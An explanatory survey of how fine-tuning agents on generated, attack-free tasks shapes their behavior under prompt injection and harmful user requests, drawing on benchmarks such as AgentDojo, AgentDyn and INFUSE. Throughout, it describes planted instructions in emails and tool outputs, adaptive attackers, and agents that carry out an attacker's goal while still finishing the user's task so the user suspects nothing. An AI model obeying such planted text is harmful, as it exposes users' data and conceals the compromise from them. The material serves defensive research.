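# How training AI agents on generated tasks without attacks affects their behavior under attack

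## Agent tuning, generated tasks and the attacks they leave out

An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps. It calls a tool, such as a mail search, a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next call. For example, a user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox and calendar to find the restaurant's email about Thursday's dinner and put the time and address in the calendar. The assistant searches the inbox, reads the message, and calls the calendar tool with the details. To do this job, it must read text that someone other than the user wrote.

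Agent tuning means changing such an agent so that it completes more tasks. Developers either train the model's weights (its numerical parameters) or rewrite the agent's prompt and the software around it. Much of this tuning now uses synthetic tasks, in which a language model writes the task, the tools, the data and the check for success. Most of these are clean tasks, in which nobody tries to mislead or misuse the agent. Once deployed, though, the agent will read mail from strangers, who may try to do either.

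### How developers tune agents

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model, the student, to imitate demonstrations. A demonstration is a complete record of an expert, usually a stronger language model, doing the task, with every tool call, every result and the reasoning in between. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the expert's output becomes more probable, given everything that came before it in the record. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools over many turns, writes this as maximizing the likelihood of the tokens (word fragments) that the expert model generated. In the dinner example, the restaurant's email is part of the context, and the student learns to produce the calendar call. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) finds the same pattern across methods such as AgentTuning and FireAct, in which the student imitates the full text that a strong expert model wrote.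 *PACT* points out that the student learns fixed traces even where several other routes would have worked, which is a drawback of this approach.

Reinforcement learning scores outcomes instead of using demonstrations. The agent makes its own attempts, called rollouts, and a program rewards the ones that succeed. In one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. Suppose it tries the dinner task eight times and gets the calendar entry right in six. The average reward is 0.75, so each success scores 0.25 above average and each failure 0.75 below. Training then makes the successful sequences of actions more likely and the failed ones less likely. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) gives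 the standard objective for training with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check, as maximizing expected reward minus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

Prompt optimization changes an agent's instructions without changing its weights. A search procedure proposes new wordings, runs the agent with each on a batch of tasks, and keeps the wording that scores best. This takes much less compute than training, but it depends on the batch in the same way. If no email in the batch is hostile, a sentence that would have protected the agent from a hostile email doesn't raise the score, and the search may drop it to shorten the prompt.

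### Why language models write the tasks

All of these methods need many tasks, and reinforcement learning also needs environments to run them in. *Agent World Model* (2026), which describes a pipeline that generated 1,000 artificial environments, explains why such environments are hard to obtain. Many real services have no public programming interface, and an agent may have to interact with a service thousands of times during training. Environments built by hand are hard to scale and tend to lack variety. Existing open datasets consist mostly of web search and mathematics, according to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026). A model that can generate a simulated mailbox, shop or bank on request removes much of the difficulty.

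Pipelines usually generate the data before the task. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a language model first generates the initial state of an environment, since an agent cannot cancel an order that is not in the database. The model then writes a challenging task that fits the state, the available tools and the environment's rules. Other pipelines start from existing tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes methods that make static problems or tool-calling data interactive by wrapping them in programmatic rules. For the dinner task, the first approach would produce an inbox with a few dozen plausible messages, the request, and a check that the right event appears in the calendar. The inbox would contain an attack only if the developer asked for one. Such pipelines select tasks for solvability and difficulty, and a planted instruction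 contributes to neither.

### Harmful requests and prompt injection

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a test of web agents, separates two kinds of misuse that recur in the research, one in which the user is malicious and one in which the environment is.

A harmful request comes from the user, who might tell a mail assistant to go through a colleague's messages and draft a blackmail letter. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test for this case. It contains 110 explicitly malicious tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by varying the level of detail and adding hints. The agent should refuse these requests, because nobody with a legitimate interest loses anything when it stops.

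In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent will read. For example, a user asks an assistant to add a dinner to the calendar, but a message in the inbox tells the assistant to forward private correspondence to a stranger. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *AgentDojo* that the attack is possible because language models operate directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. The agent should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Stopping work would protect the correspondence, but it would also let any stranger disable the assistant by sending a suspicious email. Evtimov and colleagues note that security scores can miss this failure, since an agent that ignores its user and halts immediately would earn a perfect score.

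Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that most instructions an agent meets in outside content are harmless and often necessary, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in first. The restaurant's email may well ask the guest to confirm through a link. So the agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose and comes from a source entitled to give it, which is harder than ignoring everything in the inbox that looks like an instruction. An agent that has learned to refuse harmful requests has had little practice at this judgment, so a good refusal record is weak evidence of resistance to injection.

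### The coverage problem

Let x stand for a context the agent may face: the user's request plus everything the agent has read so far. Let D be the task distribution, the range of contexts from which training examples come, with their frequencies. If ℓ(θ, x) is the loss of an agent with weights θ in context x (in reinforcement learning, the negative of the expected reward), then training looks for the weights that minimize the average

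L(θ) = E_{x∼D} [ ℓ(θ, x) ].

If D gives attacked contexts zero weight, training may fail to separate a safe mail assistant from an unsafe one. Suppose one version treats emails purely as information and the other obeys any command it finds in them. They behave identically on an inbox without commands, so L is the same for both and training does not favor the safe one. If some of the clean tasks contain useful instructions in emails, as realistic ones would, the obedient version may complete more of them, and training would then favor it.

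Because the training tasks contain no attacks, the tuned agent's behavior under attack must come from elsewhere. Some of it comes from the base model, which already had some habits of refusal and suspicion before tuning. The rest comes from generalization. The same weights produce behavior in clean and attacked contexts, so a change made for clean tasks will usually shift behavior under attack too, in a direction that nobody chose. The drift penalty in reinforcement learning restrains this shift only indirectly, because training computes the penalty on the contexts it samples, which are all clean.

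The obvious remedy is to mix attacked examples in:

D = (1 − λ) · D_clean + λ · D_attacked,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the attacked share. The loss splits the same way, into (1 − λ) times the clean loss plus λ times the attacked loss. At λ = 0 the second term vanishes. At λ = 0.1, one example in ten contains an attack, and an agent that obeys it pays for doing so. Training on such examples so that the agent learns to resist them is called adversarial training. The formula hides a second choice, which is what goes into D_attacked. If every attacked example uses the same stock phrasing, the agent may learn to distrust the phrasing and nothing more, and the coverage problem returns one level down.

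At λ = 0 the mathematics leaves three outcomes open:

- **Clean tuning erodes resistance.** In a clean dataset every request deserves compliance and every instruction met along the way is safe to follow. The agent may learn compliance as a general habit and lose some of its inherited caution.
- **Resistance stays as it was.** Changes needed for better tool use may hardly touch the behavior that matters under attack. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports a result of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which it finds maintains the safety guardrails of language models.
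- **Results under attack improve through competence.** An agent that keeps better hold of the user's goal over twenty steps may be harder to distract, and may complete the dinner task despite the hostile email, though nobody taught it anything about attackers.

After tuning, the same agent might refuse fewer harmful requests but finish more of its users' tasks under prompt injection, so comparing a single "safety score" before and after tuning would be close to meaningless.

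### Willingness times ability

Debenedetti and colleagues defined three measures that most later work has kept. Clean utility (they call it benign utility) is the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which it still completes the user's task. They also require that the attack leave no side effects, a condition that later benchmarks often drop. Attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Without the side-effects condition, the same run can count toward both utility under attack and attack success. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a paper on training models against injection, notes that an agent can carry out the malicious call and then complete the user's task. The user may then see that the task is done and not suspect an attack.

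Attack success itself has two factors:

attack success = willingness to try × ability to finish.

Willingness here is the share of attacked runs in which the agent starts on the attacker's task, and ability is the share of those started runs in which it finishes. Evtimov and colleagues found that their agents began following the planted instruction in 16% to 86% of runs but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 started in 86% of runs and finished in 17%, or about one in five of those it started. Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a warning in its prompt, started in half the runs and finished in 3.6%, or about one in fourteen of those it started. When the researchers labeled another agent's actions by hand, they saw it click irrelevant elements and get lost while its reasoning showed that it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. They called this "security through incompetence".

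Comparing attack success before and after tuning can mislead, because the rate depends on both how often the agent tries the attacker's task and how often it finishes what it tries. Suppose an agent tries the attacker's task in 80% of attacked runs and finishes 30% of those attempts. Attack success is 0.8 × 0.30 = 24%. Tuning on tasks without attacks then makes the agent better at using tools, so it finishes 75% of its attempts, but it is as willing to try the attacker's task as before. Attack success rises to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. A reader who saw only the two success rates would conclude that tuning had made the agent more willing to carry out attacks. If tuning had also cut the share of runs in which the agent tries the task to 32%, attack success would have stayed at 24%, and the comparison would have hidden a large gain in resistance.

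Low attack success can therefore reflect either caution or poor ability, and clean utility helps to tell which. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) applied this check to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, by passing known web attacks through them. The agents carried through 38 to 40 of the 44 attack outcomes that were achievable at baseline. The few losses came from the kind of execution failures that also spoiled legitimate tasks, of which the agents completed 76% to 83%. The study found no gain from selective rejection of malicious requests, but there were too few losses to rank the agents. To isolate ability on harmful requests, Andriushchenko and colleagues instead pair each malicious task with a harmless one on the same topic and report how well the agent performs on the tasks it does not refuse.

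### Two test suites, and attackers that learn

The AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks simulate an assistant with tools and plant an attacker's instructions in what the tools return. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, Slack, travel and banking). Pairing each task with the attacker goals for its setting gave 629 attacked cases at release; the version that *Meta-SecAlign* used has 949. Program code checks the resulting state of the mailbox or bank account to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn because they thought AgentDojo allowed easy shortcuts. Only 6 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks require the agent to change its plan, so a defense can look excellent by fixing the plan at the start and forbidding everything else.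 AgentDyn's 60 tasks, in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all require replanning, and each contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent needs. They take 7.1 steps on average, against AgentDojo's 3.5, and yield 560 attacked cases. CaMeL, a defense that had brought attack success on AgentDojo close to zero with good utility, completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

By default, both suites use static attacks, whose text is fixed in advance, rather than adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the agent does. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any specific attack, and they intended others to add stronger attacks to AgentDojo. The warning also applies to training, because Li and colleagues think newer models, such as the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families, were probably already trained on the common attack templates.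 The default template succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9% of AgentDyn cases, while attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to each scenario succeeded in 3.0%. The second rate is still low, but the difference suggests that the model resisted the default template partly because it was familiar with it.

How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on how many attempts it gets. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) had language models attack other language models over as many as 15 rounds. Only the attacker remembered earlier attempts. Across 945 contests, the attack success rate was 0% to 1% after one round and 7.9% to 16.8% after 15, depending on the defender. More attempts would raise the rate even for an attacker that learned nothing, so the paper also reports a control on three scenarios with the number of attempts held equal. Attackers that could see their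 own history won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers that could not won none. Saved attacks worked 67% of the time when replayed against the model that had originally fallen for them, but only 12% of the time against other models. A fixed set of attacks collected from one agent can therefore make a different agent look safer than it is.

### How vulnerable agents are now

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent measurement. It gave 19 models a command line and 40 long tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, and hid instructions drawn from 56 attack scenarios in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. Of the 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 had no defense. In those, a language model acting as judge found the agent compromised 19.6% of the time on average, and programmatic checks for concrete traces of the attack found 15.4%.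 The judge's rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The lowest rate, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is an artifact of a spending cap that cut its runs short, and the researchers caution against reading it as robustness. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of runs, against 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 also completed the user's task in 94.3% of its attacked runs. These shares total more than 100%, so it must have served both the user and the attacker in at least a fifth of runs. In its transcripts, GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for legitimate prerequisites and carried them out alongside the requested work. Most other models completed fewer tasks under attack, and average task completion fell from about 63% to just over 50%.

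These rates come from one minimal software setup. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex, commercial products with more structured tools, only 22% worked again. Results also differ between older and newer models. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attacked eight web agents on nine simulated websites. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 20.4% of runs, compared with 15.2% for one that picked its attacks at random. The agents completed 61.9% of the users' tasks without attacks and 44.4% under the adaptive ones. The researchers also recorded how often an agent clicked on the planted element at all, which comes close to measuring willingness directly. GPT-4o did so in 75% of the relevant runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 2%. Clicking takes no skill, so incompetence cannot explain the two low rates. However, these two models did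 what the attacker wanted in about a third of runs when the attacker could append text to the user's own instruction, which is not possible through an email or web page.

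## What task-generating pipelines put into agent training data

Agent World Model is a good pipeline to inspect closely because its makers published both the generator and its output, and listed what they left out. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it to produce 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks.

### How Agent World Model builds an environment

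The pipeline follows the order in which engineers build software. A language model (GPT-5 in the main runs) starts from the names of 100 popular websites and proposes further scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. A classifier keeps scenarios in which users create, read, update and delete records, and drops those that mainly publish content, such as news sites. The pipeline then removes near-duplicates and limits the number of scenarios in each category, so that shops do not make up too much of the collection.

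For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks that an agent can complete through tool calls, without clicking around a page. Every task begins after the user has logged in, which keeps the tasks simple but means agents trained on them get no practice with access control.

The model works out which database tables the tasks require and fills them with sample records, about 129 per environment, so that every task is possible from the start. For example, a task about returning a pair of shoes needs records for a customer, a delivered order and the shoes. Next the model designs a set of tools, 35 on average, and writes about 2,000 lines of Python to run them. Each tool call reads or changes the database, so a purchase the agent makes is still recorded there during later calls.

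Last, for each task, the model writes code that checks for success by comparing the database before and after the run. A language model judge reads the result and the transcript and decides whether the agent completed the task (reward 1), completed part of it (0.1) or failed (0). A malformed tool call ends the run at once with a reward of −1. An agent with 8 billion parameters scored 65.9 on a function-calling benchmark when trained with both the code and the judge, 60.0 with the code alone and 55.5 with the judge alone.

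When a stage produces something that can run, the pipeline runs it and returns any error message to the model, which has up to five attempts to fix the problem. The whole process costs about $57 per 100 environments.

None of these steps produces a record whose author wants something different from what the user wants. The sample records are there to make tasks possible and to add variety, so an agent will do well on these tasks if it believes whatever it reads.

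### What the agents gained

With limited computing power, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on 526 of the environments and 3,315 tasks, using Group Relative Policy Optimization with 16 attempts per task. They then tested the agents on three benchmarks that the pipeline had not targeted. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 53.8 to 65.9 on BFCLv3, which tests function calling, from 26.4% to 33.5% on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and from 6.7% to 11.2% on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. The smaller and larger models also improved on all three, though one gain was barely half a point. The smallest model got much worse when trained on only ten environments, but improved substantially with 100 and more with 526.

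One score fell, from 76.4 to 70.8, for the 8-billion-parameter model in BFCLv3's hallucination category. This category tests, among other things, whether an agent holds back when no available tool fits the request. Wang, Xu and colleagues think the likely cause is their format reward, which always encourages tool use and penalizes refusals. The pipeline also generates no scenarios in which refusing is the right answer. The evidence is modest because the other two models' scores hardly changed, but the drop is a harmless example of the coverage problem, since the training tasks never called for restraint.

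### Accidental noise and deliberate attack

The agents did encounter failures during training, where about 4% of rollouts hit a runtime error. In a sample of 100 environments, GPT-5.1 found at least one bug in 74%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one in 83%. Manual inspection traced 44% of the bugs to inputs that the code did not handle, such as a missing value, and 14% to operations that conflicted with the database's constraints.

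Wang, Xu and colleagues report that the agents encountered only this accidental noise. They did not test corrupted database rows, malicious tool outputs or planted instructions. They warn that an over-eager agent could in principle access data without authorization or make irreversible changes, and they say adversarial robustness must be tested before production use. The environments are public, so anyone could add attacks and run such a test, but nobody appears to have published one.

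It is tempting to count the bugs as a mild form of robustness training. The trouble is that a bug does not depend on the agent, whereas an attacker chooses an output because of what the agent will do with it. Let o be a tool output. If faults come from a fixed distribution N, training on them lowers an average loss:

E_{o∼N} [ ℓ(θ, o) ].

An attacker who can plant any output from a set A looks for the worst case:

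max_{o∈A} h(θ, o),

where h is the probability that the agent does what the attacker wants. The average can be tiny while the maximum is close to 1. Suppose an agent mishandles 10 of 10,000 equally likely outputs. A random fault hits one of them 0.1% of the time, which training will hardly register. An attacker who finds one can use it again and again.

Faults and attacks also affect the reward differently. A fault tends to interfere with the user's task. If the mail search fails, for example, the assistant cannot find the restaurant's address, so agents that cope with the failure get more reward. But an agent can obey a planted instruction and still complete the task. If the check covered only the calendar, a run that also forwarded private mail would get full reward. Adding hostile text to a generated environment would therefore teach the agent little about resisting attacks unless the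 check also penalized side effects such as the forwarded mail.

Experience with runtime errors does little to help an agent spot misleading outputs. A runtime error usually looks like an error, and a sensible agent retries or reports it, whereas a misleading output looks like a routine part of the task, such as a note that guests must first send their contact list to confirm a booking.

### Harder tasks without an adversary

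Some pipelines deliberately add complications and faults to the tasks they generate. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) describes one called COVERT. It starts with simple, validated examples, each with one tool, a clear request and a known answer, then makes them harder while keeping the correct tool call for scoring. If the user in the original example asks for Tesla's share price, the harder version may refer to the company indirectly, offer several similar but useless tools, or bury the price in a long system log. The right answer stays the same, so a program can score the agent by matching. Other changes alter what the agent should do. If the request lacks a detail that the tool needs, the agent should ask for it. If the tool returns a connection error or incorrect content, the agent should report the problem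 instead of inventing a price. A small language model judges these cases.

The agents improved mostly where COVERT had added difficulty. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters rose from 69.3% to 81.2% at recognizing that no tool was relevant, while its overall BFCLv3 score rose from 56.5% to 59.9%. On another benchmark, ACEBench, a 7-billion-parameter version rose from 36.5% to 50.7% in the category that includes noisy and faulty outputs. Both models fell by about a point on BFCLv3's multi-turn tasks, which need long, connected interactions that COVERT does not simulate.

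Incorrect content in a tool output is fairly close to deception, and COVERT sometimes also puts misleading context in the system prompt. But nobody stands to gain from the error, and it does not steer the agent toward any particular action. Xu and colleagues ran no attack tests, so it is unclear whether the training helps against planted instructions. It might help if the agent learned to compare every output with the user's request, but it would help much less if the agent learned to recognize error messages. One of their printed examples would teach neither habit, because the assistant announces a finished publishing plan with 36 posts after the tool returns only maintenance notices.

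Other researchers focused on generating many tools. In *SynthTools* (2025), Castellani, Ye and colleagues had a language model work from broad fields down to specific tools, for instance from financial trading to options strategies to an option price calculator. After filtering, they had 73,883 tools in 6,800 environments. A language model simulates these tools, with no program behind them. It reads the tool's description and the current state of the task, checks the call, and writes the response, which can be an error for a faulty call or a report that a flight is full. The researchers refined its instructions until it was reliable, and in a manual check of 200 responses, 94% were correct. They tuned the simulator to give the agent truthful outputs, though it could presumably write hostile ones too.

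*Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) leaves even less room for a hostile output. Its pipeline, RandomWorld, defines 73 basic types of data, such as month names, film titles and prices. A language model invents a plausible name and description for each tool, but a random generator for the right type produces the output. A tool that returns a price draws a number between 1 and 5,000 and stores it, so that repeating the query gives the same answer. It returns an error only when the input has the wrong type. Training used 12,000 environments built from 550 generated tools and six handmade calculators, with irrelevant tools added as distractors. A month or a price cannot contain an instruction, so these outputs give the agent no reason to separate data from instructions.

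Reusing existing datasets can spread such gaps. For *UniToolCall*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 390,060 training examples, but generated only 2,937 of them and took the rest from ten public datasets. Whatever those ten datasets have in common, including what they all lack, carries over into the combined set.

*SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks that target the mistakes of the particular agent in training. The agent serves simulated customers in a bank, shop or airline, also simulated, under written rules. A language model reads the agent's failed attempts, identifies the mistake and the rule it broke, and writes new tasks that invite the same mistake. In the bank, it identified 47 kinds of failure. In one of the most frequent, a customer miscounts their cash back and claims to be owed more, and the agent gives in and opens a dispute although the records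 show no underpayment. The new tasks contain a lure, such as a persistent customer, two similar accounts or a balance just past a threshold.

A 27-billion-parameter model passed 60.8% of the banking test tasks after training with SENTINEL, compared with 55.8% after the same reinforcement learning on the original tasks alone. SENTINEL had used 78 generated tasks by step 45. Replacing the original tasks with 486 tasks generated without considering the agent's failures gave a pass rate of 58.3%, so the choice of tasks mattered more than their number in this experiment.

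A SENTINEL lure resembles an attack more than a bug does, because it exploits a weakness of this particular agent. But SENTINEL can find only the weaknesses that its environments expose. It looks for them in the agent's failed attempts and in company rules that no task has used yet. If an agent would obey a hostile email but never receives one, it never fails for that reason, and the generator has no failure to build on.

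### Customers who ask for forbidden things

Wang, Lu and colleagues cite two other pipelines described in more adversarial terms, though in both the pressure comes from the user. EdgeGen generates requests that violate business rules, and GAIS injects what its makers call adversarial policies.

In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract up to five rules from a company's policy document and combine them into scenarios that break one or more. For example, a customer might ask to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie at a shop that forbids exchanges between product types, and the agent should refuse. They also compared training sets of equal size with and without such requests, scoring the agent's best progress on each test task from 0 to 1. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.39 after training on permitted requests, and to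 0.67 after training on requests that each broke one rule. A slightly larger model started at 0.89 and scored 0.88 after training on permitted requests and 0.92 after training on the rule-breaking ones.

This directly compares training data with and without a difficult kind of user, and the results favor including one. They are tentative, though. The benchmarks had only 10 to 15 scenarios each, and the smaller model's score fell to 0.24 on requests that broke two rules. When people reviewed ten airline runs that the automatic evaluation had marked successful, they confirmed six.

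In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built GAIS from the code of real tool servers. They wrote rules for each environment, then generated some tasks that complied with the rules and others in which the user asked for something forbidden and tried to persuade the agent to do it anyway. Training only on compliant tasks produced better function calling than training only on rule-breaking ones, but training on both produced the best. They conclude that the agent needs both kinds to learn the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests, and that too much refusal training limits its general ability. If the same holds for attacks, the attacked share λ can be too high as well as too low.

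Neither pipeline gives the agent practice with prompt injection, because the tasks teach it to turn down the user, not to ignore an outsider.

### Attacks that go unreported

The table compares the seven main pipelines. "None reported" means that the paper describes no test, though the researchers may have run one.

| Pipeline | What varies | Attacker in the tasks | Robustness to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
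| Agent World Model, Wang, Xu and colleagues | Scenario, database, tools, task | None; accidental bugs only | Not measured, as the researchers state |
| COVERT, Xu and colleagues | Requests, distractor tools, noisy and faulty outputs | None; some misleading context | None reported |
| SENTINEL, Wang, Lu and colleagues | Customers and records, aimed at observed failures | No outsider; customers press for forbidden things | None reported in the main text |
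| SynthTools, Castellani and colleagues | Fields, tools, simulated responses | None in the tool simulator | Headline results cover tool use only |
| RandomWorld, Sullivan and colleagues | Tools, chains of calls, distractor tools | None in the generated outputs | Headline results cover tool use only |
| EdgeGen, Abichandani and colleagues | Combinations of broken rules | No outsider; users ask for forbidden things | None reported in the main text |
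| GAIS, Shi and colleagues | Tools, dependencies between calls, rules | No outsider; users try to evade rules | None reported in the main text |

Other pipelines generate attacks along with tasks. One of them, ARLAS, which *AdvSim2Real* (2026) discusses as related work, trains an attacking model and a defending agent against each other.

The contents of the large laboratories' generated tasks are harder to establish. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that DeepSeek, for its V3.2 model, and the Qwen Tongyi team described pipelines for generating environments but released neither the pipelines nor the environments. Outsiders therefore cannot check those environments for attacks. NVIDIA published tool-calling data in its Nemotron post-training dataset, and Shi and colleagues analyzed it alongside two other public datasets. In all three, more than three quarters of the tools only retrieved information,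 and most tasks needed few connected steps. The analysis did not count attacks, so it does not show whether the data contain any.

A laboratory may also report how its finished model behaves under attack. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model that runs on the user's own device, describes a test on 949 attacked AgentDojo cases. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the attacker and revises its injection until it succeeds or has made six attempts. The score depends on everything that went into the model, including any separate safety training, so readers cannot tell from even a good score whether the generated tasks contained attacks.

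## Web and coding agents fine-tuned on harmless demonstrations

Makers of task-generating pipelines have rarely tested their agents under attack. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, using agents trained on existing datasets of clean tasks. They fine-tuned five language models on demonstrations of harmless web or coding work and compared how each handled harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Three models went through both kinds of training and two through coding only, giving eight comparisons. The tuned agents completed more harmful tasks in all eight and refused fewer in six.

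### Where the demonstrations came from

Neither training set consisted of fully synthetic tasks. For the web data, Hahm and colleagues cite *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model wrote new tasks based on the agent's failures, but only in a later reinforcement learning stage. The supervised stage, whose data Hahm and colleagues presumably used, relied on the training set of WebArena-Lite, a collection of tasks on five simulated websites such as a shop and a forum. According to *VisualAgentBench* (2024), five of its authors made that set by writing about 40 task templates by hand, along with a script to solve each one, and filling the templates with different items. Language models reworded the instructions for variety, and the scripts then produced 1,186 demonstrations.

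Language models did more of the work in creating the coding dataset, CodeActInstruct, which comes from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). It contains 7,139 demonstrations of an agent solving problems by writing and running Python. The problems come from five older datasets and cover fact-finding, mathematics, programming, questions about tables, and household chores in a text simulator. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Claude models wrote the solutions. The dataset includes only successful runs and favors those in which the model hit an error and then fixed it. Refusals could not have passed this filter, so a model trained on it saw thousands of examples of an agent persisting with a task but no refusals.

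The study is therefore only indirect evidence about generated tasks. It does test the condition that matters here, training data in which nobody tries to misuse the agent.

### Two harmless benchmarks and two harmful ones

Hahm and colleagues measured the web agents' clean utility on WebArena-Lite's 165 test tasks. For the coding agents, they used 124 household chores from MINT-ALFWorld, such as cooling some lettuce and putting it on the countertop. The coding agents had practiced this kind of task, since 2,031 (28%) of the CodeActInstruct demonstrations came from the same simulator.

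They built a benchmark, WebDojo, for harmful requests on the web. It has seven simulated websites, including a marketplace, a forum and a mail service. Each site has ten harmful tasks and ten harmless ones with similar wording. For example, one harmful task is to buy an illegal drug at the marketplace, and the matching harmless task is to buy bananas. The tasks are short, and the harmful ones take at most four steps. A program checks the page to see whether the agent completed the task, and looks for phrases such as "I can't" to detect a refusal. The main evaluation used 63 of the 70 harmful tasks.

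Hahm and colleagues tested coding agents on 2,085 cases from RedCode-Exec, an existing benchmark of harmful requests. The cases ask the agent to run risky code in an isolated environment, for example to delete the system file that holds user accounts. Some are ambiguous, such as a request to copy a system configuration file to another folder, which an administrator might reasonably make. This ambiguity may partly explain why most of the models seldom refused even before tuning.

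In both benchmarks of harmful tasks, the user makes the request, and no outsider plants instructions in a page or file. The study therefore measures loss of refusal and provides no evidence about prompt injection.

### Results for the five models

The table gives percentages before and after tuning. The last column roughly measures ability by dividing the harmful tasks an agent completed by those it did not refuse.

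| Agent | Clean tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Completed, of those not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web: Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 35 → 67 |
| Web: GLM-4-9B | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 28 → 57 |
| Web: Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 15 → 65 |
| Code: Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 51 → 68 |
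| Code: GLM-4-9B | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 73 → 73 |
| Code: Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 62 → 89 |
| Code: GPT-4o-mini | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 | 50 → 67 |
| Code: Gemini-2.0-flash | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 | 63 → 80 |

Hahm and colleagues interpret these results as a consistent trade-off in which tuning makes agents more capable but less safe. The rise in completed harmful tasks is large and occurs in every row. But completing a harmful task takes ability as well as willingness, and judging by the refusal rates, the relative contributions of the two seem to have differed a great deal between models.

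### Lost caution or new skill

Before tuning, the three open models could barely operate a website. Llama completed 4 of the 165 clean web tasks, Qwen completed 5 and GLM completed 9. An agent that cannot operate a website will also fail at harmful tasks there, such as buying illegal drugs, even if it is willing to do them.

Qwen's results on the web fit this explanation well. Before tuning, it refused 2 of the 63 harmful tasks, completed 9, and neither refused nor completed the other 52. After tuning, it refused 8 and completed 36. Qwen rarely refused even before tuning, and tuning seems mainly to have taught it to use the sites. GLM's refusals barely changed, from 2 to 3, while its completions doubled from 17 to 34.

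Llama did refuse less often on the web, with refusals falling from 20 to 5, but its completion rate on the tasks it did not refuse also nearly doubled. If that rate had stayed at 35%, fewer refusals alone would have raised harmful completions from 24% to about 32%, but they rose to 62%. So even for Llama, new skill probably accounts for most of the rise on the web.

On code, all five models refused less often after tuning. Both before and after tuning, GLM completed 73% of the tasks it did not refuse, so its harmful completions rose only because it almost stopped refusing. Gemini lost most of its refusals and also completed a larger share of the tasks it did not refuse. Qwen and GPT-4o-mini each refused only about three percentage points less often, so most of the increase in their harmful completions must have another cause.

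The clean coding score does little to identify that cause. GLM's score on household chores more than tripled, while its completion rate on the harmful code it attempted stayed the same. Llama's household score did not change, yet its completion rate on harmful code rose from 51% to 68%. Household tasks such as putting lettuce on a countertop evidently require different skills from running system commands. Formatting may matter too. The RedCode-Exec prompt asks for code between the same markers that CodeActInstruct uses, so a tuned agent may finish more tasks simply because it has learned to use the markers correctly.

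This way of separating skill from caution has limits, because an agent that does not refuse may still not be trying, and a text match will miss refusals phrased in unusual words. The harmless twins in WebDojo would make a better control, since they require nearly the same clicks as the harmful tasks. In a later experiment, the tuned web agents completed 69% to 76% of the harmless twins and 53% to 63% of the harmful tasks. Hahm and colleagues do not report these figures for the untuned models. If the untuned models also failed most of the harmless twins, that would confirm that they completed few harmful tasks because they lacked the skill.

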